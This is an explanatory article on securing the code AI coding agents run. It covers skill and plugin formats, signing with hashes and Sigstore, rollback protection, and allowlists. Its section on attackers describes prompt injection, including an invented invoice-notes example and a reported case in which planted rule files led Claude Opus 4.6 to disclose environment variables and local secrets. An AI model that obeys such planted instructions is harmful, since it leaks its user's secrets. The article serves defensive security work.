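# Code signing, allowlisting and sandboxing for the programs AI agents run

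## What code agents run and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and call web services to finish a task a person has set. The model itself only produces text, and a program called the agent runtime (some developers call it a harness) turns that text into action. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, runs the command the model returns, and sends back the result. It also applies permissions, which determine whether a command runs at once, waits for the user's approval or fails. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agent runtimes for programmers.

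People extend these runtimes with packages from outside parties, much as they add extensions to a browser. A package is any installable unit, including everything in it, and a registry (or marketplace) is a catalogue from which people install packages. On a developer's own machine, the code in a package usually has the same access to files, passwords and the network as the developer. As Anthropic's documentation puts it, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." Code signing, allowlisting and sandboxing are older software-security practices that developers now apply to such packages.

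### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder of written instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have since adopted it. The only required file is SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The runtime loads a skill in stages, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. At startup, the names and descriptions of all installed skills enter the model's context (the text it can currently see). The full instructions load when a task calls for the skill, and other files load only when needed. Li and colleagues point out that when the agent runs a bundled script, only the output enters the context, not the source code. The model therefore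 cannot review a script it runs this way.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in November 2024. The runtime may launch the server as a local process or connect to it at a web address. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies go into the model's context.

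A plugin bundles several of these pieces into one installation. Claude Code plugins can also include hooks, which are commands that the runtime executes at set moments, such as after every edit, without a request from the model. Red Hat, a maker of Linux and developer software, warns that a hook set for the start of a session runs before the user types anything.

Until recently each runtime had its own plugin layout. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and GitHub published a common format on 6 August 2026. It covers skills and MCP servers and leaves hooks to each runtime's own folder. The Agent Plugins specification allows ten top-level fields in the manifest, the file that lists a package's name, version and similar facts. None of the standard fields holds a requested permission or a value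 that would identify the package's exact contents. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists permissions, publisher identity and signatures among the matters left to each runtime. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (2026), Google's Hou, Wang and Blount defend the omission by arguing that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different responsibilities to their users. That is a fair argument for a packaging format, but the omission means that a plugin can be strictly checked in one runtime and not checked at all in another.

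The newer formats gave up restrictions that applied to ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to April 2024. Those plugins ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in their manifests, and had to be reviewed. They were also hard to write, and few people used them.

### An example: invoice-export

Invoice-export is a skill invented for this example. Its folder holds an instruction file, a Python script and a small PDF binary, a compiled program that people cannot read as text. The script reads invoice records from one folder, calls the binary to write each one as a PDF into a second folder, and sends a summary to one host, the company's accounting service. The author declares exactly the access this requires, which is to read the first folder, write to the second and contact that host. Each item is a declared permission, a kind of access listed as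 needed by a package.

The skill format has no standard field for folders or hosts. Its optional allowed-tools field lists tools that may run without further approval, but Agent Skills marks this field as experimental, and support varies between runtimes. A free-text compatibility field can mention network access. Invoice-export's author would have to put the folder and host names under custom keys in the metadata field, and these would restrict the skill only if a runtime's developers had written code to enforce them.

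### Four kinds of code

The script and the binary are in the folder from the start, so anyone can examine them and record their exact contents before installation. The binary takes more skill to inspect.

The Python script may also need a dependency that is not in the package, such as a spreadsheet library from PyPI, the public registry for Python. If the script doesn't specify an exact version, the installer downloads the current one when the script runs. Li and colleagues describe the Python tool uv doing this without notifying the user, so a reviewer can approve the script before anyone has published the harmful release of the library. Installing dependencies this late is ordinary. Anthropic's security-guidance plugin, for example, downloads a software kit with pip, Python's installer, on its first run. Installing a dependency can also run code. OpenClaw's *Security audit* of a plugin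 named Knox tells users to inspect the plugin's install scripts first, because npm, the JavaScript installer, can run arbitrary code.

A third kind of code is fetched from a web address while the package is running. The reviewer sees only the instruction to fetch it, and whoever controls the address can serve harmless code during the review and different code afterwards. Legitimate plugins may also fetch code this way, since Anthropic's manifest format accepts a link to a bundled MCP server in place of the bundle.

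The model writes the fourth kind of code. For example, if a user asks it to export only last quarter's invoices, it may write a short command to filter them. Because the model writes the command moments before it runs, no publisher has signed it and no registry holds it. The controls that remain are the runtime's approval prompt and the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a running program can reach. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. The package still affects this code because its instructions influence what the model writes. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore counts both prose instructions and scripts as part of what a skill does.

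### From publication to update

Most checks rely on a few mechanisms. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. A signature is made with a publisher's private key and shows that the key's holder endorsed those exact bytes. Provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built, and from what source. A scanner inspects a package before installation and returns a verdict. Pinning restricts an installation to one exact version, hash or commit (a recorded state of a code repository). An allowlist is a list of what may run, and everything else is blocked.

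| Stage | What happens | Checks that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The author uploads the package or pushes it to a repository | Publisher identity, signature, provenance |
| Review | A registry or a customer inspects it | Scanner, human reading, size limit |
| Download | The bytes travel to the user's machine | Comparison with an expected hash, signature check |
| Installation | A user or administrator admits the package; installers may fetch dependencies | Allowlist, pinning, consent to declared permissions |
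| Loading | The runtime reads the files into a session | A second comparison with the approved hash |
| Execution | Scripts, binaries and model-written commands run | Sandbox, approval prompts, monitoring |
| Update | A new version replaces the old one | Every earlier check again, plus a comparison of permissions |

The number of these checks that run in practice depends on the registry and the runtime. Li and colleagues report that the major community registries require no security review before publication. Anthropic reviews MCP connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

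Sources disagree about whether Claude Code plugins are pinned. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that plugin updates come with no version pinning and no content hash. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the community registry ties each plugin to a specific commit. Anthropic's manifest also has a version field that holds most plugins at one version until the author changes it. Red Hat's statement is therefore too broad, but it has a point about the version field, because the plugin's author can put any text there regardless of what the files contain.

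When installing a skill, the user approves a description and whatever files they happen to read, but the skill can then use everything the agent can do, in every later session. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. It widens at loading, because the format has no step that compares the skill's files with the version the user approved. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, a developer's blog post and so weaker evidence, reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI also does not recompute hashes of skill files between sessions. Execution varies most. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and can run with the user's full access in Claude Code, where isolation is optional.

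An update sends the package through the cycle again, but the old approval stays in force. Approval is tied to the skill's name rather than its contents, so a changed version of invoice-export keeps the consent given to the first. The Agent Plugins specification also requires a runtime to keep a separate data folder for each plugin, for files such as downloaded dependencies and generated code, and to preserve that folder when the plugin changes. Withdrawal works even less well. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign in which hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines.

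### Who attacks, and from where

A malicious publisher can put malicious code in a skill from the start, as in the 2026 malware campaign on the ClawHub registry, or release a clean skill and add the code once enough people have installed it, and the publisher's signature is genuine in either case.

Someone who takes over an honest publisher's account or repository gains more, because existing users receive the harmful version as a routine update. Red Hat concludes that securing plugins means securing their repositories. It recommends that nobody, including senior maintainers, merge a change without a second reviewer, so that an attacker can't merge harmful code with one stolen account.

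Another attacker alters the package after it leaves the publisher, either in transit or on the user's disk. On disk, the change may come from another package, since code with the user's write access can modify other skills and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many runtimes load at startup.

The last attacker leaves the package alone and instead writes text that steers the agent into misusing legitimate tools, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, instructions in an invoice's notes field could make invoice-export leak data without any change to the skill itself. Red Hat describes a real case in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official registry that passed rule files from the project folder to the model through a trusted channel. Researchers at Pluto Security planted such files, and Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed environment variables and local secrets in all five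 of their tests. The attack passed the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic regards that dialog as the security boundary and closed the report as working as designed.

Li and colleagues cite a survey that found 17,822 of 142,836 published skills drew on untrusted external instruction sources. In its *Security & Privacy* guidance, OpenAI tells plugin authors to assume that prompt injection will reach their server and to request only the access they need.

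### Tampering and unauthorised functionality

These attackers cause two kinds of failure. The first is tampering, where someone changes the bytes after approval, for example by replacing the PDF binary the company approved. The second is unauthorised functionality, where the bytes are unchanged but do more than was agreed, for example because the approved script had always read saved passwords as well as invoices. A hash comparison can detect the replaced binary, but it will correctly pass the password-reading script every time because the script hasn't changed.

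Wu and colleagues define the second failure precisely. Let *D* be the set of capabilities that a skill's metadata declares and *A* the set found in its code and instructions. Undeclared capabilities are those in *A* but not *D* (*A* ∖ *D*), and declared but unused ones are those in *D* but not *A* (*D* ∖ *A*). Their method sorts behaviour into 29 capabilities. For invoice-export, detecting a capability as general as reading files would not by itself show that the script opened the wrong folder.

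The method found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. A classifier that combined rules with a language model attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These percentages are estimates of motive, not counts of confirmed attacks. A control that treated every mismatch as hostile would refuse most of the registry.

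An approval has to specify which bytes it covers before anyone can tell whether they changed. If a library that a skill depends on changes while the skill folder stays the same, the change counts as tampering only if the company's approval covered the library too.

Defenders have taken three approaches to securing the code that agents run. The first is to run only code that matches a trusted signature, a recorded hash or an allowlist entry. The second is to run code in a sandbox, so that even hostile code can reach only the files and hosts the sandbox leaves open. The third is to check a package's behaviour before trusting it, by comparing what it does under analysis or in trial runs with what its author declared.

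## The case for signatures and hashes

In 1996 Microsoft released Authenticode, a system for signing ActiveX controls, small programs that web pages could offer for download. These controls ran with the visitor's full access to the computer, much as plugins now do on a developer's machine. The publisher signed the control, and Microsoft's browser checked the signature and showed the publisher's name before the visitor agreed to run it. Microsoft compared this to boxed software in a shop, which people bought because they knew the maker and could see that the wrapping was intact. Sun Microsystems instead confined its rival downloadable programs, Java applets, in a sandbox.

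NVIDIA and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops security tools for open-source software, now make a similar argument for AI. The OpenSSF designed a format for signing machine-learning models, and NVIDIA uses it to sign skills.

### Why origin and integrity come first

NVIDIA argues that trust in a skill "should come from verifiable integrity and authenticity, not from implied provenance alone." Integrity means the files are the ones the publisher released, and authenticity means the publisher is who the user thinks it is. Provenance is implied when a user sees a familiar company name next to a listing. NVIDIA notes that many registries can identify who uploaded a package, but far fewer let users check the files after downloading them.

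Signatures and hashes are appealing partly because they give exact answers. A computer can check whether a script is byte for byte the one NVIDIA released, and for a folder the size of a typical skill, this takes a fraction of a second. Two careful reviewers can still disagree about whether the script is harmful, and the answer may depend on what the user wanted from it.

A signature also stays with the files, so the user doesn't have to trust every company that handles them. NVIDIA distributes its skills through an installer from the software company Vercel and plans to list them on ClawHub, the registry that hosted the 2026 malware campaign. Someone who gets an NVIDIA skill from ClawHub can check it against NVIDIA's certificate without trusting ClawHub.

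In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, signing is the last of several stages, after a security scan, a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work, and a written "skill card" that names its owner and known risks. The signature is meant to show that the published folder is the one that went through those stages. Without it, a customer can't tell whether a clean scan report describes the folder on their disk.

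The OpenSSF argues for signing because the team that deploys a model is usually not the team that trained it, and most skills are also made by one team and used by another. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) adds that signed records help a company trace which version it was running, which speeds up the response to an incident. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, calls model signing a foundational concept.

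Red Hat points out that a user who reruns a plugin installation may get whatever is on the repository's default branch at the time, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards. If the runtime accepted only signed releases, that commit would be useless to an attacker who couldn't also sign. How much this helps depends on where the publisher keeps the key. Some projects let the repository's own automation sign each release, so a harmful commit may be released with a valid signature.

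### Verifying a folder

A hash function takes one string of bytes, but a skill is a folder of many files. The publisher therefore signs a list that describes the folder. For invoice-export, the publisher's tool would do the following:

1. Compute a hash for each file, *h*₁ for SKILL.md, *h*₂ for the Python script and *h*₃ for the PDF binary.
2. Write a list *L* that pairs each file's path with its hash, in a fixed order such as alphabetical order by path.
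3. Sign *L* with the publisher's private key and save the result as a separate signature file.

When the runtime loads the skill, it repeats the work on the files it actually has:

1. Check the signature on *L*, and check that the key behind it belongs to a publisher the user trusts.
2. Hash every file now in the folder.
3. Compare the new hashes with *L*, and refuse the skill if a hash differs, a listed file is missing or the folder holds a file that *L* doesn't mention.

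The signed list of hashes needs a fixed order because two computers can list the same folder in different orders. A signature covers exact bytes, so a reordered list would fail verification even if no file had changed. The list also needs each file's path, because a list of bare hashes would still match if someone swapped the names of two genuine files.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this is weaker because people can combine validly signed files that never belonged together. Someone could pair the script from one release of invoice-export with the binary from another, and every signature would pass. Packing everything into one archive and signing that would prevent mixing. Red Hat objects that a small change would then require re-signing and redistributing a file of many gigabytes, which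 is a real problem for models but hardly one for a skill of a few kilobytes. For skills and plugins, a better reason to sign a list is that it leaves them as ordinary folders. The designers of Agent Plugins chose folders over archives so that people could inspect a plugin with standard tools.

All of this relies on a property called second-preimage resistance. Given a file *x*, it must be infeasible to find a different file *x*′ with *H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*), where *H* is the hash function. Otherwise an attacker could make a harmful script with the same hash as the approved one, and the comparison would pass. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit value. Each random attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so a brute-force search needs about 2²⁵⁶ (1.2 × 10⁷⁷) attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, that would take around 4 × 10⁴⁸ years.

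An attacker who writes both files needs fewer attempts. A dishonest author might prepare a harmless script and a harmful one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review and ship the other. Any matching pair will do, and finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. Resistance to this attack is called collision resistance. At the same speed the search would still take about 11 billion years, but older hash functions have failed in this way. The makers of the Flame malware, which researchers discovered in 2012, used a collision in the MD5 function to forge a Microsoft code-signing certificate. The collision defeated the hash comparison inside the certificate's signature, and Microsoft responded by withdrawing trust from the certificates involved. Nobody has published a practical attack of either kind on full SHA-256.

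A check at installation can't detect later changes to the files, so Zeph, a small agent runtime, records SHA-256 hashes when a user installs a plugin and checks the files against them each time it loads the plugin. This needs no publisher key, so a runtime can do it for every package, including unsigned ones. But it only shows that the files are the same as when they were installed, so it can't detect files that were already wrong then.

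### NVIDIA's signed skills

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) dates from June 2025. Maruseac and his co-authors at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA designed it for models that consist of many files, such as weights, configuration and tokenizers. An OMS signature is a single detached file that sits beside the content and leaves it unchanged. It has three layers. The innermost is the list of paths and hashes, written as an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software. An envelope around the list holds the signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Publishers can use a company's own certificates, a bare key pair or the free signing service Sigstore.

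Red Hat's post includes a demonstration. Its author signed an IBM language model and verified it, then deleted one configuration file and verified it again. The second verification failed with a signature mismatch.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how the company applies the format. Each skill folder has a file named skill.oms.sig at its top level. By default the signature covers everything in the folder, including the instructions, scripts, reference documents and assets, except the signature file, which can't contain its own hash. To verify a skill, the user installs the open-source model-signing tool and gives it the skill folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate. The tool checks the signature first and then recomputes the file hashes, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) confirms. In strict mode the check also fails if anyone has added a file.

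NVIDIA tells users to run the check on the final installed folder and to repeat it after any local change. In its *Release Checklist*, NVIDIA also tells its own staff and other publishers to sign the exact folder that passed review and to verify the published copy before announcing it.

This design is sound, but the instructions for using it have gaps, most obviously in how they handle added files. The documentation recommends strict verification for production, but both sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement turn on an option that ignores unsigned files. A user who copies either command will get a success message even if the folder contains an extra script. This is riskier for skills than for model weights, because an agent can read and run any file in a skill folder, while a stray file beside a model's weights may do nothing.

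Exclusions need similar care. The tool skips git-related files by default, and the publisher can exclude others. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the signer and the verifier must use the same settings. An example in Sigstore's documentation excludes README.md, which is reasonable for a model because its README is written for people. But an agent may treat any Markdown file in a skill as instructions, so excluding one can leave part of the program unsigned.

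NVIDIA tells users to download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate, and a new user's check would still succeed, though it would fail for users who had saved the old certificate. Users can avoid this by getting the certificate once through a separate channel and keeping it. The verification tool is itself a PyPI package, and NVIDIA recommends, for its signed models, that users compare the tool's hash with a known value when they install it.

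Another limit is that a signature can cover files the security review skipped. NVIDIA's signature covers the whole folder, but its pipeline scans only a selected part for security problems and excludes evaluation files, among others. A customer therefore can't infer from the signature that NVIDIA scanned every file.

In practice, the biggest weakness is probably that someone has to run the verification command. NVIDIA leaves this to users or their automated build systems, and says it is "publicly experimenting with" skill signing. Authenticode affected ordinary people because the browser checked signatures for them. When installing agent plugins, a Microsoft toolkit likewise verifies each signature against a set of trusted keys before it writes anything to disk. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates models in Kubernetes, a system for running programs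 across many machines.

### Short-lived certificates and public logs

A traditional signing key is a secret that its owner has to guard for years, and anyone who copies it can sign as the owner. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, replaces this long-lived secret with a new key pair for each signature. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a ten-minute certificate that ties the new public key to that login. The tool then signs the package's list of hashes, sends a record of the event to a public log called Rekor and deletes the private key. An automated build can do the same with its own identity, such as the name of a particular GitHub workflow.

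Users will verify the package long after the certificate has expired, so they need the log entry as evidence that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Rekor is append-only, meaning its operators can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without detection. It arranges entries in a tree of hashes in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor sends only the hashes next to the path from that entry to the top. A log of *n* entries requires about log₂ *n* of these hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. The verifier combines them with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed top of the tree.

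The log also lets publishers discover misuse, because if someone signs a package in a publisher's name, the log records it. Publishers have to check for this themselves, and the Sigstore developers tell signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Signers also give up some privacy. Sigstore's tool for signing software containers warns that the log may record the signer's email address and that nobody can remove it later.

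Verifiers must state whose signature they expect. Anyone with a Google account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a stranger's signature is mathematically as valid as the author's. IBM therefore tells users of its signed models to check for one particular IBM address.

Short-lived certificates replace the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen account. This seems worthwhile for most small publishers, who already protect their GitHub accounts but have no safe place to keep a key. Short-lived certificates do little to stop an attacker who has taken over the account, though the attacker's signatures leave a public trace.

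OpenSSF would like to go further and have model hubs (registries for models) sign each model on upload and display a "signed" status. That would bring signatures to publishers who would never set up signing themselves. But users would again have to trust the hub to some extent, because a signature would be only as reliable as the hub's control over who may upload for an organisation. NVIDIA argued, in part, that users shouldn't have to rely on that control.

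### Build provenance

The author's signature on the invoice-export folder doesn't show which source code the PDF binary inside came from, and a reviewer can't read the binary. The author may have compiled it on an infected laptop.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, deals with this through build provenance. The build service writes a signed record that identifies the finished file (the record's "subject") by its hash and lists the service that built it, the source and the settings. A company checks that the hash matches the binary it received, that it trusts the build service, and that the source is the repository and commit it reviewed. The levels in SLSA's name describe how hard the record is to forge. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out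 of reach of the project's build steps.

With good provenance, a reviewer can read the source instead of the binary. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes, a second party can compile the source and compare hashes without trusting the build service. But if somebody gets harmful source code into the repository, the service will still build it correctly and accurately record where it came from.

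### Stolen keys and old releases

If invoice-export's author learns that somebody copied the signing key in March, the author can revoke the key by publishing a statement that it is no longer valid. This protects users only if the runtime fetches the statement and acts on it, so the runtime's developers have to decide what happens when it can't fetch the statement. If the runtime keeps running skills, an attacker who controls the network can prevent the revocation from taking effect by blocking the statement, but if it stops, every network failure disables every skill.

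An author who revokes a stolen key also has to give the date from which it can't be trusted. Releases signed before that date are still fine, but the thief can backdate the signature on a malicious package. A timestamp from a trusted third party solves this because the thief can't backdate it. Without timestamps, revocation invalidates the good releases along with the bad ones.

Sigstore's certificates expire so quickly that revoking them is seldom useful. But if an attacker signs a harmful release during an account takeover, the package keeps passing verification because the log records that it was signed while the certificate was valid. Runtimes would also need a list of rejected hashes. The list would also cover copies that remain on users' machines after a registry deletes a malicious package, as happened in July 2026. NVIDIA's verification instructions have no revocation step, and Animus,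 a small project that lets authors sign their own plugins, lists a revocation system as out of scope for version 0.2.

Old releases are a problem even if nobody steals anything. Suppose version 1.0 of invoice-export has a flaw that lets a crafted invoice overwrite files, and version 1.1 fixes it. Version 1.0 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who controls the download can serve it to a user who asked for the latest version. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this kind of replay among the five powers of the attacker in its formal model, along with intercepting, injecting, assembling and taking apart packages.

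The standard defence comes from The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software updaters. The registry signs an index of current releases, and the index has a version number *v* and an expiry date. The user's machine stores the highest number it has accepted, *v*ₘₐₓ, and accepts a new index only if *v* ≥ *v*ₘₐₓ and the date hasn't passed. The version number prevents a return to an old index. The expiry date prevents an attacker from hiding new releases by resending the current index forever, and it is the main protection for a first-time user, who has no *v*ₘₐₓ yet. An author who needs to go back to older code publishes it again under a higher number.

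A package's signature has to cover its name and version as well as its files. One publisher may sign many packages, so if the signature didn't cover the name, an attacker could deliver a different genuine package in place of the one the user asked for. Grafana, a dashboard program with its own plugins, puts a plugin's name, its version and the hash of every file in one signed document. StreamNook, a small software project, also signs its index and refuses a plugin whose stated version differs from the index entry.

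A company can get much of this protection without the registry's help by keeping a lockfile, a private record of the exact hash of each package it has approved. An old release then fails the check because its hash doesn't match the recorded one. According to Bhardwaj, the tool MCPShield does this for MCP server settings. But someone has to update the lockfile with every release. For many skills, a lockfile may be the only option, since Bhardwaj reports that the OpenClaw marketplace doesn't require a signature for publication.

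### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

The Agent Plugins specification doesn't require a signature, hash or checksum, and publishers can't add one to the manifest in a way that every runtime would recognise. If a publisher adds a "signature" field to the ten standard fields, a conforming runtime must report it, ignore it and load the plugin anyway. A publisher could put a hash in the section reserved for one runtime, but runtimes that don't implement that section must ignore it.

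The rules on versions would also make rollback protection difficult, because a runtime can't always tell which of two releases is newer. The version field is optional, and a runtime must not reject a plugin merely because its version doesn't follow the usual numbering scheme.

Some of the other rules help with signing. A runtime must refuse any package file whose real location is outside the plugin's folder, so a plugin can't use a link to bring in a file that a signature on the folder wouldn't cover. But two features let a plugin use code from elsewhere. First, the settings for a tool server may name a program that is already on the user's machine. One of the specification's own examples names npx, which can download and run packages from the npm registry, and a signature over the plugin would cover the npx setting but not the code that npx fetches. Second, the plugin can use code from its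 writable data folder, which is separate from the package.

A publisher can put a detached signature such as skill.oms.sig in the skill folder, but the format doesn't require runtimes to look for it. Daniel Vaughan reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI, which supports the format, has no signing or content-hash pinning for skill files. Runtimes already find everything else in the format by fixed location, so a fixed file name for an optional signature would have suited it, and each runtime could still have chosen which keys to trust.

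### Six cases

Suppose each time invoice-export loads, a company's runtime checks it in strict mode against a short list of trusted keys. The table shows what happens in six cases.

| Case | What the checks find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters one byte of the PDF binary | The binary's hash differs from the signed one | Refused |
| Someone adds a second script to the folder | The new path isn't on the signed list | Refused, unless the company ignores unsigned files |
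| A stranger edits the package and signs it again | The hashes and the signature agree, but the key isn't on the trusted list | Refused |
| An attacker serves version 1.0 after version 1.1 repaired a flaw | The hashes, signature and signer all pass, and only a remembered version number or a lockfile shows that the release is old | Refused only with rollback protection |
| The author signs a script that also reads saved passwords | Every check passes | Accepted |
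| The signed script downloads another program when it runs | Every check passes, because the download isn't part of the folder | Accepted |

The stranger's package fails only because the company has decided in advance whose keys to trust. Choosing those keys is a form of allowlisting. If the runtime let users trust any new key by clicking a button, some would click it.

The password-reading script contains unauthorised functionality, which comparing bytes can't detect. NVIDIA states that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe, and malware has carried valid signatures many times. Once somebody discovers that the passwords have been stolen, the signature still helps investigators, because it ties the script to the author's key and gives every other customer an exact hash to search for.

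A signed script can pass the check and then download a program that was never checked. An honest author can prevent this by writing the program's expected hash into the script and having the script refuse any download that doesn't match. Because the signature covers the script, it also covers the hash and, indirectly, the downloaded program. Python's installer has a mode that checks libraries this way. The method doesn't work for content that is meant to change, such as the replies of a remote MCP server, and a dishonest author will leave the check out.

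## The case for allowlists and size limits

An allowlist blocks every program that an administrator hasn't named, a policy known as default deny. Antivirus software, by contrast, blocks only the programs it recognises as harmful. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard version of default deny. "Whitelist" is an older word for allowlist.

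Advocates of allowlists mainly argue that attackers increasingly write malware for a single target, so no antivirus company has seen it before. An allowlist blocks this malware because nobody has approved it. The administrator has to keep a complete record of the company's own software, which is much less work than keeping a record of all malware.

The same argument applies to skills. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that an attacker can run a public scanner against a malicious skill as often as they like, and adjust the skill until it passes. Adjusting it doesn't help against a list of approved hashes, since the new version's hash isn't on the list either.

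### What a rule can match

An allowlist rule has to recognise a program by something, and Sedgewick and colleagues compare five attributes.

| Attribute | What an attacker needs to do | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Save a file in the permitted folder, which is easy unless only administrators can write there | Low, because one rule covers everything in the folder, including patches |
| File name | Give the malicious file a permitted name | Low |
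| Size | Make the malicious file the same length | High, because most updates change the size |
| Publisher | Sign as the publisher, or use one of its old releases with a known flaw | Low, because the rule changes only for a new publisher or a new key |
| Hash | Find a second file with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function | High, because every patch needs a new entry |

Sedgewick and colleagues advise against using the path, name or size alone unless strict access controls protect the files. They consider a combination of signature and hash the most accurate, but warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden. When a publisher releases a patch, the administrator checks its signature and adds its hash to the list. Someone also has to remove the old hash, or the flawed version can still run.

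Suppose a company approves 40 skills from 10 publishers, and each skill changes twice a month. Hash rules then require 80 new entries and 80 removals a month. Publisher rules require no work until the company adds a publisher or a publisher changes its key, but they also admit anything else those publishers sign.

Many products reduce the work of maintaining an allowlist by letting an administrator name a trusted updater, such as the company's patch-management software, whose installed files are added to the list automatically. If a company gave a runtime's plugin updater this status, it would be approving every new plugin version without reviewing it. Cross-signing, which Sedgewick and colleagues mention only in a footnote, suits skills better. The publisher signs a release, and the company adds its own signature after reviewing it. The runtime then only has to require the company's signature,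 but someone still has to review each release.

NIST's guide recommends starting in audit mode, where the software logs unlisted programs but doesn't block them, so administrators can find out what the list would break. In enforcement mode, the software either blocks unlisted programs or prompts the user about each one, much as Claude Code prompts the user before running a command outside its built-in read-only set.

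Default deny suits some computers much better than others. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend it for high-risk machines, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. They consider it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally, and they expect a larger organisation to need dedicated staff. Default deny is a poor fit for a developer's laptop on which an agent installs libraries and writes scripts all day, but a machine whose agent does one job in an automated pipeline is much more like the kiosk.

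### Allowlists of packages

The simplest rule for agent packages is to allow everything from one registry. Like a path rule, it is only as strong as the control over who can publish there. VentureBeat reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills up to early February 2026 and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Eight of the malicious skills were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its results, so a rule that allowed all of ClawHub would have admitted them.

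Trail of Bits therefore recommends that organisations run their own registries, decide who may add or update a package, and pin each package to a version. The firm publishes a curated collection of skills that others can use. It also notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available in Claude on the web and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

A publisher rule is more precise if it limits what each publisher is approved for. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, built a runtime that accepts a publisher's key only for a stated purpose. It refused all 14 test packages whose signers were unknown or approved for something else. With the publisher check switched off, it refused only two of them.

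A list of package hashes, such as the lockfile described earlier, is the strictest of these rules. A company that keeps one knows exactly which packages its agents can install, but it doesn't know everything that will run, because packages use interpreters.

### The interpreter problem

Python and the command shell are interpreters, programs that run other programs supplied as text. When invoice-export's script runs, the operating system starts Python and gives it the script. An allowlist that covers only executable files compares Python's hash with the list, finds a match and lets Python start. It would do the same for a script that steals passwords, so a rule that permits an interpreter permits every script it is given.

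Blocking Python would stop the password-stealing script, but it would also stop invoice-export. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some products can block a scripting language only by blocking the program that runs it. Others can allowlist individual scripts, which a company would want for invoice-export.

Listing scripts works only if the interpreter checks the list. On Windows, PowerShell can do this and restrict scripts that the company's policy doesn't cover. But most interpreters also accept code passed directly in a command, as agents often do, and then there is no file to hash. Even when the model saves a script to disk, no administrator has listed it. Strict enforcement would block much of a coding agent's work, so most companies will have to allow the interpreter and rely on a sandbox to contain its scripts.

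A language model raises the same problem for allowlists as the Python interpreter, because it acts on prose much as Python acts on code. A company that allowlists an agent runtime by its hash has approved a program that will follow the instructions in any skill it loads. An allowlist for agents therefore has to cover each skill's SKILL.md file as well as its scripts.

### Allowlists of commands

Many runtimes also keep a list of commands that the model may run without asking, and compare each command with the list before passing it to the shell. This check is difficult because one line of shell text can join several commands, insert the output of one into another or overwrite a file. A checker that looks only at the first word will approve the whole line if that word is on the list.

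*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions that builders of agent runtimes have to make. Joshi's rule for shell commands is to approve one automatically only if the checker can read it exactly. Joshi suggests this as one of ten rules to start with, but Joshi's own runtime, Crewroom, doesn't yet meet it.

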